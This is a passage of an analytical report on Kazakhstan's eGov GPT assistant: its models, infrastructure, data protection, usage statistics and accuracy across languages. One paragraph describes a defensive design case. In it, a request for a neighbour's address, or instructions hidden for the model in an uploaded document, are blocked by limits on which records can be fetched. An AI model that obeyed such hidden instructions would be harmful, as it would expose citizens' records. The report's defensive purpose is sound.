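| Language models | Interpret messages and write replies | Konyashkin names AlemLLM as one of several |
| Alem.Cloud | Runs the models | The ministry says so of "alem.gpt", the assistant in a self-service center |
| National AI Platform | Gives agents access to models and state databases | Inferred from NITEC's product list |
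| Government gateway | Carries records between agencies | Inferred from how eGov works |
| QazTech | Hosts state systems and sets common standards | Documented for the eGov 3.0 portal, not for the assistant itself |

### Three national models, mostly with foreign roots

Konyashkin has described AlemLLM as the country's main national model, according to Ahn. The other models that eGov GPT can use have not been named. KazLLM and Sherkala are obvious candidates, because NITEC's *Sovereign computing infrastructure* presents them alongside AlemLLM as national language models. NITEC describes KazLLM as a model for government services and Sherkala as a light one for fast answers. A system with all three could send simple messages to Sherkala and difficult ones to a larger model, though officials have not said that eGov GPT works this way.

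| Model | Developers | Parameters | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | 01.AI and Kazakh partners | 247 billion | Not stated | 1.3 trillion tokens |
| KazLLM | ISSAI, Nazarbayev University | 8 or 70 billion | Llama 3.1 | Over 150 billion tokens |
| Sherkala | Inception, MBZUAI, Cerebras | 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 45.3 billion tokens |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from.

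The first model was KazLLM, released in December 2024 by ISSAI, an AI institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana. According to ISSAI (2024), its team collected, translated and in part generated the training text, drawing on Kazakh websites, news and online libraries as well as translated English text. But the team started from Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had already trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so Meta chose roughly 99% of the text behind KazLLM. Astana Hub reported early on that developers were already using KazLLM to build assistants for eGov, but this was well before eGov GPT opened.

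Sherkala also starts from Llama 3.1. Inception, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology group G42, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, developed it with the American chip company Cerebras. They trained it further on text in Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish. Inception and MBZUAI's paper *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat* describes a custom tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break long Kazakh words into many small pieces, which makes them slower and more expensive to process.

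AlemLLM is by far the largest of the three. Kazakhstan launched it in 2025 in partnership with 01.AI, according to *Kazakhstan, Sinovation Ventures discuss AI and startup ecosystem dev't* (Usmanova, 2025). *Nurlan Zhakupov met with Kai-Fu Lee, CEO of Sinovation Ventures and 01ai* (2026), a note from Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, describes 01.AI as a Chinese company founded by Kai-Fu Lee. Dmitry Mun, the former vice-minister, said that the country's largest model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Искусственный интеллект становится частью государственных услуг* (2026).

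AlemLLM's origin is less clear. El.kz reports that its developers created it on the "YuAI Lightning platform", which looks like a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, a model that 01.AI released in 2024. If so, AlemLLM may also be adapted from a foreign model, but this is a guess based on the name.

Officials planned from the start to use AlemLLM in public services. When the model was released for public download, The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* said it would be used in eGov and eOtinish, the appeals platform. Konyashkin's remark suggests that officials have at least partly carried out this plan, though he did not say how much of the assistant's work AlemLLM does.

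### The computers that run the models

The best evidence of where the assistant runs is the ministry's account of Jensen Huang's visit in October. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, the "alem.gpt" assistant at the self-service center uses models running on Alem.Cloud, a state computing cluster with Nvidia H200 processors. That assistant seems likely to be eGov GPT. If it is, at least the requests made at terminals are processed in Kazakhstan. The ministry did not say whether requests from the phone app are too.

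Alem.Cloud has 512 of these processors. According to NITEC, it is 104th on the TOP500, a world ranking of supercomputers, and a second Kazakh cluster, Al-Farabium, is 122nd. In August, Mun had given their ranks as 86th and 103rd. Clusters usually move down the list as newer ones join it. The ranking measures how fast a computer solves a large set of equations, which is a poor guide to how many citizens an assistant can serve at once.

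Memory is a more useful guide. AlemLLM's published version stores each parameter in two bytes, so the model takes up

247 billion × 2 bytes = 494 gigabytes

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of AlemLLM needs at least four processors, plus some memory for the conversations it is handling. The whole cluster could hold at most 128 copies, and far fewer in practice, because it also trains models and runs other agencies' agents. At the same precision, the larger KazLLM takes 140 gigabytes, which would nearly fill one processor, and Sherkala takes 16 gigabytes.

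AlemLLM needs roughly a third as much computation per token as KazLLM, though much more memory. It is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only some of which are active for each token. AlemLLM uses about 22 billion of its 247 billion parameters at a time, while KazLLM uses all 70 billion of its parameters.

### How an agent reaches state records

A language model has no information about a particular citizen's address or children unless other software supplies it. The National AI Platform is partly meant to supply such data to agents that government bodies build. The platform is connected to more than 120 of the country's more than 300 state databases, according to *Digital Qazaqstan*, a set of slides from August (Mun, 2026).

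The platform also offers language models "as a service". An agency's agent sends text to a shared model and gets an answer back, so the agency does not have to buy processors or run its own copy. Mun lists security as another advantage, because the platform works inside the closed network of state bodies. GOV.KZ's *Digitalisation* describes this network as a mix of fibre, wireless and satellite links in which each agency has its own isolated section.

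A public assistant cannot run entirely inside a closed network, because people use it from ordinary phones. It needs a controlled gateway, where software accepts a message from the internet, checks who sent it and passes on only what the internal systems require. Officials have not described eGov GPT's gateway, although it is one of the most important parts of the system for security.

Records travel between agencies through the government gateway, which dates from the e-government programme of 2005–2007. The ministry has now put a faster version into operation. More than 19 billion transactions passed through the gateway over the past year, the Government of Kazakhstan reported in August, or about 600 per second on average. The new version can carry 2.5 times as much, while the load grows by 25% a year. If the old gateway was full, the extra capacity would last about four years:

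1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 2.4

The assistant could shorten that time if it looked up records for every person who asked a question, including the many who never apply.

QazTech, the common platform for state systems, supplies much of the technology around the assistant. It opened in June 2024 and has six modules: cloud hosting, development tools, interface components, identity checks, a channel for exchanging data between systems, and security. State bodies have had to build on it since 1 April 2026. Ten of the 39 systems due to move there this year were fully working by August, and most of the rest were nearly complete. Тастанова reports that the new eGov 3.0 portal is among the products built on QazTech.

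Shared infrastructure makes it easier to apply the same security checks everywhere, but a flaw in a shared module could affect every service that uses it. The ministry says it monitors QazTech around the clock and tests security throughout development. It also says that developers now use "vibe-coding", in which an AI model writes code from a person's description, and that this has cut the time to launch a service from years to weeks or months. AI-written code can contain security flaws that its developers do not notice, especially when they are in a hurry, so the security tests matter more than before.

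### Who operates eGov GPT

The assistant's operator is most likely National Information Technologies (NIT or NITEC), the state company that runs eGov. GOV.KZ describes it as the operator of e-government infrastructure, responsible for keeping the portal running and for technical support of national databases. According to its own page, NITEC is the designated operator of the National AI Platform, responsible for building, maintaining and developing it. NITEC also won the October technology prize for "eGov.GPT". This evidence is consistent, but it does not include a published order naming the assistant's operator.

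Q.AI is a joint venture between Kazakhstan and 01.AI. Its head, Mun, often speaks about government AI, but Q.AI does not operate eGov GPT. According to Ак Жайык, the venture will create language models suited to Kazakhstan's languages, culture and law, train specialised assistants, and design AI systems for business and the state. The newspaper does not mention eGov GPT, which opened about two months before Mun's appointment became public.

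His August slides are poor evidence that Q.AI runs eGov GPT. In them, he presents eGov, the gateway and other long-established systems under Q.AI's name as "our GovTech solutions" and claims more than 20 years of experience. That fits NIT, founded in 2000, much better than a company launched in June. Q.AI may already supply models or agents to the assistant, or may do so later.

Mun left his post as vice-minister on 22 June, and news of his new job came out on 30 June. He now leads a company that hopes to sell AI to the state. As vice-minister, he worked on the AI law, which sets rules for state AI, and oversaw the launch of the domestic supercomputer. Users have an interest in knowing who checks the company's models and whether the ministry can reject them.

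Officials have not said which model receives which messages or whether any of the models is a foreign commercial service. They also have not said how long the assistant keeps conversations or whether developers may use them to train future models.

People tell a chat assistant more than they would enter in a form. A parent asking about benefits might mention a child's diagnosis, a divorce and unpaid rent in one message. The application may need only the diagnosis, but a log of the conversation would contain all three.

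### The ban on AI models that use servers abroad

At the event in August, Konyashkin said that government employees cannot use AI models that process data on servers outside Kazakhstan. The Astana Times reported the rule without naming the regulation behind it. According to Konyashkin, the domestic supercomputer makes the rule workable because officials can now use AI to summarize letters, analyse requests, translate and prepare reports without sending official documents abroad.

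Translation is an example of the problem that the rule addresses. According to slides from the ITU webinar in December 2025, officials used to move documents from protected machines to other computers and paste the text into online translation services. This was slow and risked leaks at both steps. Several bodies, including the interior ministry, now use a translation tool inside the state network instead.

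As Konyashkin states it, the rule applies to government employees and concerns where a model processes data, so they may use a foreign model if it runs on a server in Kazakhstan. eGov GPT serves citizens, but the same reasoning applies to it because it handles their records. Neither Konyashkin nor the ministry is quoted as saying that the ban covers the assistant.

A rule for government employees also does not cover the GPT-based version of eGov AI. That tool probably ran inside ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI's servers processed the questions, and citizens seeking official advice might have revealed personal details to a foreign company.

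### Data location, control of the model and protection

Officials and developers often use "sovereign" for several different things, including where computing happens, how data is protected and who influences what a model says. ISSAI (2026) compares national language models from several countries and lists a "key sovereign feature" for each. For Japan's Fugaku-LLM, it is training on a national supercomputer, which avoids reliance on foreign clouds. For Taiwan's TAIDE, it is local data security and less political bias from outside.

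It helps to ask separately where eGov GPT's data are stored and processed, who controls the model, and how well the data are protected, because a system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The Kazakh government already uses a foreign model for state work. The December slides list Google's Gemma 27B as part of a service that transcribes government meetings and writes the minutes. Gemma is an "open-weight" model, so others can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. If the service runs on a Kazakh server, as the rule on foreign servers would require, the recordings don't have to leave the country.

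Control is more divided. Google chose the training data and decides whether to release a better version. But it cannot switch off a copy that Kazakhstan has already downloaded, and Kazakh developers can train that copy further for their own purposes, although they cannot easily find out what biases or hidden behaviour the original training left behind. The same division of control applies to KazLLM and Sherkala, because they started from Meta's parameters, and to AlemLLM if it started from a model by 01.AI.

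Data protection depends mostly on the software and people around the model. A downloaded model is a large file of numbers and cannot send a recording to Google by itself. The program that runs it could send one if someone had configured it badly or tampered with it, and so could an agent with permission to open web pages. A careless administrator could expose the minutes of a meeting just as easily whether AlemLLM or another model had written them.

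Kazakhstan controls the machines it has, but a foreign supplier or government could make it harder to replace or add to them. Alem.Cloud runs on processors from an American company. Yerbol Absalyamov, ISSAI's executive director, has said that many of the government's high-performance systems rely on imported components under international sanctions. Nazarbayev University's *ISSAI Unveils Kazakhstan’s Next Generation of AI Technologies* shows that he was presenting ISSAI's own server when he said this, so he had a product to promote.

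### Leaks from domestic databases

A leak from a database in Kazakhstan is the reverse of the Gemma example. It exposed people's details to strangers even though the data were stored in the country and no foreign model was involved.

In June 2025, Kazakh media reported that a file with more than 16 million records about people in Kazakhstan, a country of about 20 million, was circulating online. The records included names, personal identification numbers, addresses and phone numbers. The digital development ministry, the predecessor of today's ministry, said it had found no break-in to state systems and that the data had probably come from private ones. eGov GPT could not have been the source, because it opened ten months later.

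It made little difference to the people on the list whether a state body or a company had lost the data. A caller who knows someone's address and identification number can convincingly pose as an official. The leak also weakens any identity check that relies on knowing such facts. The SMS code at sign-in helps because a stolen key and password are no longer enough, but it offers no protection if a caller persuades the victim to read it out.

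Linking databases increases the harm a data theft could do. The state's "digital family card", for example, combines 20 databases to describe more than 6.5 million families by income, housing, health, education and other measures, and sorts them into five groups from A to E. This helps officials find families who need support, but a thief who copied the combined data would learn far more about each family than from any one of the original databases. There is no evidence that eGov GPT uses the family card, but the National AI Platform connects agents to six times as many databases.

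One safeguard is to remove identities from data before analysts use it. Mun's slides describe this for Smart Data Ukimet, a separate system that collects data from 125 state databases for analysis. It "depersonalises" personal data with SHA-384, a standard formula that turns any input into a fixed-length code. Nobody can run the formula backwards, but if the system applies it to identification numbers without adding a secret key, an attacker can find the original numbers by trying every possible one.

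Kazakhstan's identification number has 12 digits, which sounds like a trillion possibilities. Six of them give the date of birth, one gives the century and sex, four are a serial number, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. For everyone born in the past hundred years, that leaves about

36,500 dates × 2 sexes × 10,000 serial numbers = 730 million numbers

A single modern graphics card can run all of these through SHA-384 in seconds and match the resulting codes to people. A secret key would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret. The slides give only the formula's name, so the system may already use such a key.

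The most useful safeguard for eGov GPT would be a strict limit on which records it can fetch. Suppose a user types, "I'm helping my neighbour, show me her registered address." The language model might request the address, but a gateway that releases records only for the signed-in user, and for their children where the law allows, would block the request. The same limit would contain the damage from instructions hidden for the model in an uploaded document.

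NITEC lists access control, anonymisation and personal data protection among its principles for the data sets used to train and run AI. The state's security center has also monitored e-government systems around the clock since 2019. There is no public information on whether eGov GPT has the stricter limit on records. An independent security test could establish this without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

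## What the published figures measure

Most of the numbers about eGov GPT come from the government session on August 11, 2026, and Konyashkin's presentation on August 26. They measure five different things, which news reports tend not to distinguish.

"Services available" is the number of service types a user can request through the assistant. Coverage is the share of all citizens' requests that are for those types, whether made through the chat, the ordinary form or a Public Service Center. A use is one occasion when someone opens the assistant, while a count of people includes each user once. A completed service is a request that ends with the document, registration or decision the person needed. A parent who opens the chat three times to enrol one child adds three uses, one person and one completed service, but does not change the number of services available or the coverage.

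| Quantity | Published figure | Goal for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services available | 50 in August, 51 in October | 150 |
| Coverage | About 30% in August | 70%, later 80% |
| Uses | More than 150,000 from April to 11 August | None published |
| People | More than 150,000 in one account, probably a slip for uses | None published |
| Completed services | More than 20,000 "delivered", date unclear | None published |

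The 30% coverage figure is the share of requests that are for services the assistant offers, whether or not people make those requests through it. If the same 50 services were available at launch, coverage was already about 30% before anyone used the assistant. The ministry could reach both of its year-end goals without anyone using the assistant, by adding enough services that people request in other ways.

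### Uses and people

In its account of Madiyev's report to the August session, the Government of Kazakhstan said that citizens had used the assistant more than 150,000 times, but in its summary of the whole session, it said that more than 150,000 citizens had used it. Both could be true if hardly anyone used it more than once, but a mistake in the summary is more likely. The Astana Times also reported the figure from that session as a number of uses.

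The difference between uses and users matters because people often need several attempts. If each person used the assistant three times on average, 150,000 uses would mean 50,000 people. Even 150,000 people would be only about 1.3% of the 11.7 million eGov Mobile users that gov.kz counted for 2025.

The ministry has not said what counts as a use. It could be a message, a whole conversation, an application somebody started, or a tap on the icon. If each message counts, the total will rise when the assistant misunderstands people, because they have to rephrase their requests.

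Bank CenterCredit's app offers a rough comparison with eGov GPT. Lozovaya, the bank's vice-president, said in September that customers had opened the app's public services section 3 million times since January, as Аскаров reported. That section has 45 services, almost as many as eGov GPT, and drew about 360,000 visits a month, compared with roughly 40,000 uses a month for the assistant. Some customers may only have browsed, and the bank's section was probably better known.

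### How large 20,000 is

The Astana Times reported on 27 August that more than 20,000 services had been "delivered", which is the closest figure to a count of completed services. The newspaper did not attribute the figure to Konyashkin or anyone else, and dated it only to "the earlier announcement", which could be the 11 August session or something before it. The copy of the article on gov.kz does not independently confirm the figure. "Delivered" may also include applications that an agency processed and refused.

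In 2025 people received 25.7 million services through the eGov.kz portal, according to gov.kz. That is about 70,000 a day, or 20,000 roughly every seven hours.

One figure covers a full year and the other at most a few months. Spread evenly, the portal's total for 2025 comes to about 8.6 million services in four months, or some 430 for each one delivered through the assistant. An even spread is a reasonable assumption because the portal and the app together delivered over 26 million services in the first half of that year (eGov.kz, *Since the beginning of 2025, over 26 million state services*, 2025), leaving about 25.5 million for the second half.

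The assistant appears to deliver only a small share of the services it could handle. eGov delivered 51 million services in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about 20 million every four months. If the ministry's 30% refers to this traffic, the assistant could have handled about 6 million of those 20 million. It delivered about 20,000 in four months, or one in 300.

When the ministry set out to triple the number of services, it had seen the assistant handle only a tiny part of the demand. That small share is not evidence that the assistant works badly. It was new, and people who already know where to find a certificate have little reason to describe a life situation to a chatbot.

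### Why 20,000 out of 150,000 is not a success rate

Dividing the 20,000 deliveries by the 150,000 uses gives a meaningless figure of about 13%, partly because the two counts may have different end dates. The uses run up to 11 August, but the delivery count may be weeks older. If people had used the assistant only 60,000 times by then, the result would be 33%.

Even with matching dates, the two numbers count different things. Suppose that 100 people try the assistant. Forty only have a question, and they each open the chat once and get their answer. The other 60 want a service and open the chat twice each, and 40 of them obtain it. The log would then show

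40 + (60 × 2) = 160 uses and 40 completed services

Dividing one by the other gives 25%, even though two-thirds of the people who wanted a service got it and everyone with a question got an answer.

The ratio can also overstate the assistant's success. If the assistant gives someone a certificate of registration when they wanted to change their address, the certificate counts as a delivered service. If the person comes back and gets the right service, that counts as a second delivery for the same need. So 13% is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the real success rate, which cannot be calculated from the published numbers.

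### The unknown total behind the coverage figure

Konyashkin said in August that the top ten services account for 79–80% of "all traffic from our citizens". Two weeks earlier, Madiyev said that the 50 services in the assistant, which he called the most in demand, account for about 30% of citizens' requests. If both figures refer to the same total, they cannot both be right, because the 50 most popular services include the top ten and must account for at least as large a share.

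Konyashkin may have been talking about visits to Public Service Centers. The Astana Times quotes him right after reporting the fall in visits, and a few services could plausibly dominate there because people can already do most other things from home. "Traffic" could also mean page views on the portal or the load on its servers.

It is also unclear what total Madiyev's 30% refers to. In Тастанова's Russian report, it is a share of all citizens' *obrashcheniya*, which can mean applications, inquiries or complaints. Gov.kz uses the word for the 2,737 complaints about service quality that officials examined in 2025. If Madiyev meant applications, he could have been counting 30% of those made through eGov, which would be about 15 million a year on 2025 figures, or 30% of all services that the state provides, which would be about 88 million. The number of state services provided also fell from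 341 million in 2024, according to primeminister.kz, to 292.5 million in 2025.

Another possibility is that the assistant does not yet offer some of the most popular services, and that "most in demand" was a loose description. The ministry's goal supports this. If 50 services make up 30% of requests, they average 0.6% each. To reach 70%, the next 100 would have to add 40 percentage points, or 0.4% each. The remaining services on the official register, roughly 1,150, would share the last 30%, at less than 0.03% each. Demand would be nearly level across the first 150 services and then drop to about a fifteenth.

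Demand for public services rarely looks like this. Usually a few services are very popular and demand for the rest falls gradually. The goal is easier to understand if several very popular services are still missing and the ministry plans to add them. In that case, a handful of additions could raise coverage more than dozens of others, and the ministry could reach 150 services and still fall short of 70% coverage.

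A list of the 50 services with the number of requests for each across all channels would resolve the question. The ministry must have similar data to have calculated the 30%.

### The fall in visits to Public Service Centers

People made 30% fewer visits to Public Service Centers in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. In its article about eGov GPT, The Astana Times presented the drop as a sign of the wider shift to digital services. The timing and the numbers both make it very unlikely that the assistant caused the drop.

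The assistant opened in April, so people could use it for at most three of the six months. If it alone caused the fall, and visits in 2025 were spread evenly over the two quarters, visits from January to March would have stayed the same and visits from April to June would have had to fall by 60%.

The assistant has also delivered too few services to explain a 30% fall in visits to the centers. If the centers had only a million visits in the first half of 2025, a 30% fall would be 300,000 visits, or 15 times the 20,000 services the assistant delivered. The real number of visits was probably much higher, since El.kz (2025) reported more than 8 million services in 2024, apparently in the centers' self-service areas alone.

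That figure was 45.7% lower than in 2023. El.kz attributed the drop to bank apps, eGov and the 1414 contact center, so people were moving away from the centers well before eGov GPT existed.

The ministry does not credit the assistant either. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, the fall came from moving four popular services online: first-time vehicle registration, cadastral passports for property, residence registration and digital signatures. Madiyev also uses residence registration as an example of a request to eGov GPT, so the assistant may have contributed a little, but putting services online would have caused most of the fall without it.

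What fell by 30% is also unclear. In the account of Madiyev's report, the figure is for applications to the centers' operators, while in the government's summary of the session it is for visits. Someone who uses a terminal at a center instead of queuing for a clerk makes one fewer application to an operator but still visits the center.

The ministry could estimate the assistant's effect by comparing services that joined it in April with similar services that did not. If visits fell by 35% after April for the first group and by 30% for the second, the assistant might account for the extra five percentage points. Visits for the two groups would need to have followed the same trend before April, and the ministry would need to leave out any service that it moved online at about the same time.

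### Progress towards the year-end goals

By the latest counts, the ministry had made little progress towards its goal of a total of 150 services. Astana TV reported 51 in October, and Ahn still put the number at about 50 at the end of November.

Nobody appears to have published newer figures for uses, users, completed services or current coverage. At the October session, Madiyev said the AI in eOtinish had processed more than 3.2 million appeals, but for eGov GPT he gave only the number of services and the goals. Bektenov told the ministry at the same session to work faster on public services, according to the government's account, which the news site Nomad republished.

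The coverage goal rose from 70% of citizens' requests to 80% of "total traffic". Konyashkin had also used the word "traffic" when describing the top ten services. The ministry may have set a more ambitious goal or started measuring something else. If Madiyev and Konyashkin meant the same thing by "traffic", ten services would be enough to reach 80%, and the other 140 would hardly affect whether the ministry met its goal.

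The 2029 goal of halving the time it takes to obtain a service is the only one that describes something a user would notice. To measure progress, the ministry would have to publish how long each service takes now and whether that time starts with the person's first search or when the agency receives the application. The assistant can shorten the search, but it has little influence on how quickly an official decides.

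### Figures that would show a benefit

Ahn argues that usage counts cannot show whether a request typed in Kazakh at a terminal in Shymkent leads to the right service on the first try. Four other measures would come closer to showing this, and the ministry could probably calculate most of them from records it already keeps.

The completion rate is the number of people who obtained the service they wanted, divided by the number who came to the assistant for a service it offers. It should exclude people who only had a question. The ministry should report correct refusals separately, because turning down someone who does not qualify is not a failure of the assistant. It should also publish the rate for each service, since thousands of easy certificate requests could hide a high failure rate in school enrolment.

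Time saved has to include the people for whom the chat did not work. Suppose that a service takes ten minutes with the ordinary form and four minutes by chat, but that 30 people in 100 fail in the chat after four minutes and then fill in the form. The average is

4 + (0.30 × 10) = 7 minutes

The assistant then saves three minutes, half of the six that successful users would report. A fair comparison also needs similar users in both groups, because people who choose the chat may be less familiar with eGov. The ministry could show the assistant prominently to a random half of app users and compare how long each half takes to get the same service.

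Repeat requests reveal problems that a count of deliveries doesn't show. If someone asks for the same thing again within a few days, or obtains one service and immediately applies for a similar one, the first attempt probably went wrong. Some repeats are harmless, such as a second certificate for a second employer, so the repeat rate is most useful when compared with that of the ordinary form.

Corrections include values users change before signing, applications they withdraw, and applications agencies send back because of a mistake in the form. Only the last two clearly count against the assistant. The confirmation screen is there so that users can correct details such as a flat number, and a very low rate of such corrections could mean that people are signing without reading.

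Complaints are a poor substitute for these measures. Gov.kz's summary of 2025 reports 2,737 complaints, or about one for every 107,000 services. At that rate, 20,000 services through eGov GPT would most likely produce no complaints, even if the assistant had sent hundreds of people to the wrong form.

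## Accuracy in Kazakh, Russian and mixed speech

Even a well-measured completion rate can hide a difference between languages. Suppose that 80% of requests to an assistant are in Russian and 20% in Kazakh, and that it succeeds with 92% of the Russian requests and 72% of the Kazakh ones. The overall rate is

(0.80 × 92%) + (0.20 × 72%) = 88%

Requests in Kazakh fail three and a half times as often as requests in Russian, although the overall success rate looks respectable. If half of the people who write in Kazakh gave up and switched to Russian, the overall rate would rise to 90% even if the assistant got no better at Kazakh.

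According to Ahn, people can type or speak to eGov GPT in Kazakh or Russian. Konyashkin has said that it also works in English and understands the mixed phrasing people use in daily life. In February, El.kz reported that national language models in eGov were expected to give all citizens access to public services, whatever language they use. A large gap in accuracy between languages would raise a legal problem, because Kazakhstan's law bans discrimination by language.

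The sources cited here contain no accuracy score for eGov GPT in any language and no collection of user complaints about it. The available evidence comes from its predecessor, eGov AI, and from research on other models.

### One request in three forms

Ahn's example of a lost identity card shows why the languages pose different problems. The wording below is illustrative, and each version means "I've lost my identity card, how do I get a new one?"

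| Form | Request |
|---|---|
| Kazakh | Жеке куәлігімді жоғалтып алдым, жаңасын қалай аламын? |
| Russian | Потеряла удостоверение личности, как получить новое? |
| Mixed | Удостоверениемді жоғалтып алдым, как получить новое? |

Kazakh builds long words by adding endings. In the first version, *куәлігімді* is *куәлік* ("card") plus an ending that means "my" and another that marks the object of the verb. The last letter of *куәлік* also changes, so a simple keyword search for it would miss this message. A language model can learn that the two are forms of the same word, but only if it is trained on enough Kazakh text.

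Developers have far less Kazakh text than Russian text to train models on. Of every 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, about three are in Kazakh and 605 in Russian, according to The Diplomat (2025). Developers can partly make up for this by collecting Kazakh text themselves. *SozKZ* (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 9 billion tokens of Kazakh, with a tokenizer made for the language. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the starting point for KazLLM and Sherkala, on over 1,600 times as much text.

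Spelling is another difficulty. Kazakh has nine letters that Russian lacks (*Saidzoda-Kazakh-EmbeddingGemma-300M*, 2026), and people writing informally may replace them with similar Russian ones. In *Loanword or Switch?* (Savelyev, 2026), a language identification program correctly labelled "құдай сақтады" ("God protected us") as Kazakh, but labelled the informal spelling "кудай сактады" as Kyrgyz.

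The mixed request starts with a Russian noun that has Kazakh endings, continues with a Kazakh verb and ends with a question in Russian. If an assistant picks one language and passes the request to a separate Kazakh or Russian program, either choice is wrong for part of the request. A single model trained on both languages can process the whole request, but it still has to choose a language for the reply.

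### How often people mix the languages

Counting mixed messages is difficult because everyday Kazakh contains many Russian loanwords. Savelyev counts "Качествосы жақсы, арзан" ("The quality is good, it's cheap") as Kazakh because the grammar is Kazakh throughout, even though the first word is Russian with a Kazakh ending. "Курьер молодец, уақытында әкелді" ("Well done to the courier, it came on time") is mixed because it has a Russian clause followed by a Kazakh one.

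Savelyev first used a cruder rule, which labelled Telegram messages as mixed if they contained letters specific to each language. This rule picked out 27,628 messages, but a check by hand confirmed only 460 of them. Savelyev then labelled 3,076 messages by hand and used most of them to train a language model to identify mixed messages. On the messages kept back for testing, the model found 95% of the mixed ones, and 95% of those it labelled as mixed were mixed.

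Savelyev applied this model to a large collection of Telegram comments and customer reviews. In *100,000+ Movie Reviews from Kazakhstan*, Yeshpanov (2026) sorted film reviews by hand under a similar rule. Both collections are mostly in Russian.

| | Comments and customer reviews (Savelyev) | Film reviews (Yeshpanov) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 281,409 | 96,749 |
| Kazakh | 33,695 | 2,639 |
| Mixed | 16,364 | 1,114 |
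| Mixed, as a share of all texts | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| Mixed, as a share of Kazakh and mixed texts | 33% | 30% |

The last row matters most for a public service. Mixed texts are rare overall, but when people use Kazakh online, they mix in another language about a third of the time, so an assistant that handled Russian and standard Kazakh perfectly could still fail many Kazakh speakers.

These shares are only a rough guide to what people write to eGov GPT. One person labelled the texts in each study, and the counts in Savelyev's larger collection come from the model's predictions. People may also write more carefully to the state than in a film review.

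People choose which language to write in partly based on what they think is acceptable. Yeshpanov found that the first Kazakh review on the film site dates from 2011, about ten years after the site opened, and that some early reviewers asked permission to write in Kazakh. If eGov GPT receives few requests in Kazakh, that could be because people expect Russian to work better.

### The two scores for eGov AI

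The state has tested an assistant in Kazakh at least once. According to slides from the ITU webinar in December 2025, the Kazakh version of eGov AI answered 84% of 2,475 questions correctly. The slides also give 86% for a general version of the assistant, without stating the language or the number of questions.

Staff of an organisation labelled "НАО" in the slides carried out both tests by hand. The organisation is almost certainly Government for Citizens, the state company that runs the Public Service Centers, because another slide uses a fuller abbreviation of its name. Another state company, NITEC, apparently presented the results, since the webinar programme from ITU (2025) lists two of its project managers as speakers.

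With 2,475 questions, chance has little effect on the Kazakh score. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,475) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points either way. If the questions were a random sample of what people ask in Kazakh, the assistant's real accuracy would probably be between 82.6% and 85.4%.

The same calculation is impossible for the general version. Its margin of error would be 3 points with 500 questions and nearly 7 with 100. Even with 2,475 questions, a two-point difference between the versions would be near the limit of what chance could produce.

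The main problem is that the general test may not have been in Russian, and more questions would not solve it. If the test was entirely in Russian, the gap between the languages was two points. If half of its questions were in Kazakh and the assistant got 84% of those right, it must have got 88% of the Russian ones right to average 86%, and the gap was four points. The tests may also have differed in difficulty or used versions of the assistant from different months. The scores are therefore compatible with equal accuracy in both languages, better results in Russian or better results in Kazakh.

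Neither score necessarily reflects how well the assistant would answer the public. Staff know the official names of services, which makes their questions easier to answer. But they also looked for the first agent's weak areas, and questions about those would be harder than average. Developers then used the results to train the agent further, according to Astana Hub. If staff later repeated the same questions, the score would have risen even if the assistant was no better at answering new ones.

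According to the slides, the general version improved during development from 48.2% at the start to 71.7% in a second wave of testing, 75.3% in a third and 86% in the manual test. Part of the last rise may come from a change of method, because the slides describe only the final figure as manual. To widen the trial, the developers sent push notifications to more than 700,000 users. Questions from those users would be much better evidence than questions from staff, but the slides don't include any results from them.

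All these scores measure answers to questions. eGov GPT also has to choose the service and prepare the application, so it could do worse than eGov AI even if it were better at Kazakh.

### What research on other models adds

In *Large Language Models in Educational Measurement of Kazakh Language Proficiency*, Baizhanov, Sabyrov and colleagues gave five models 138 multiple-choice questions from the Kazakh language part of the 2024 Unified National Test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 answered about 37% correctly. If each question had four options, guessing would earn about 25%.

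Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between the models still shows that a model can be very capable in English and weak in Kazakh. The developers of KazLLM and Sherkala tried to correct this weakness by giving smaller versions of Llama extra training in Kazakh. A test of Llama itself cannot measure how far they succeeded.

A high score on a multiple-choice exam is good evidence that a model knows standard Kazakh grammar and vocabulary. Routing a message to the right service also involves choosing from a list, but a message about a lost card may contain slang and leave out a necessary detail. Exam questions are complete and correctly spelled, and one of the options is always right, so they don't test whether the assistant can ask for missing details or recognise that it offers no suitable service.

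Search tests resemble routing more closely. *Saidzoda-Kazakh-EmbeddingGemma-300M* describes a small model that matches texts by meaning. The original model ranked the right passage first for 60.8% of questions in Kazakh, and further training on Kazakh questions raised this to 78%. Of 194 models with published scores on the same test, 33 scored higher.

If eGov GPT finds services this way, the choice of search model could matter as much as the choice of language model. A score of 78% would be poor for an assistant that acted on the first match, but it could be good enough for one that showed the user the three closest services, if the right one was usually among them. Service names may be harder to tell apart than the general reading passages in this test.

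Research on mixed language has focused on other tasks. In *Low-resource Machine Translation for Code-switched Kazakh-Russian Language Pair*, Borisov, Kozhirbayev and Malykh (2025) collected 618 Kazakh sentences from social media that contained some Russian. The sentences averaged about 12 words and punctuation marks, of which about 2.8 were Russian. They compared machine translations of these sentences into Russian and asked people to rate 100 of them.

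| Translation | Average human rating |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 4.75 |
| Google | 3.49 |
| The researchers' best model | 3.09 |
| Yandex | 2.80 |

An assistant that translated every message into Russian before choosing a service would therefore lose some of the meaning, though newer translation systems are probably better. In the same study, automatic scoring placed Yandex well above the researchers' model, but human raters preferred the researchers' model. People who speak both languages should therefore judge eGov GPT's replies, at least until the ministry has shown that an automatic score agrees with their judgments.

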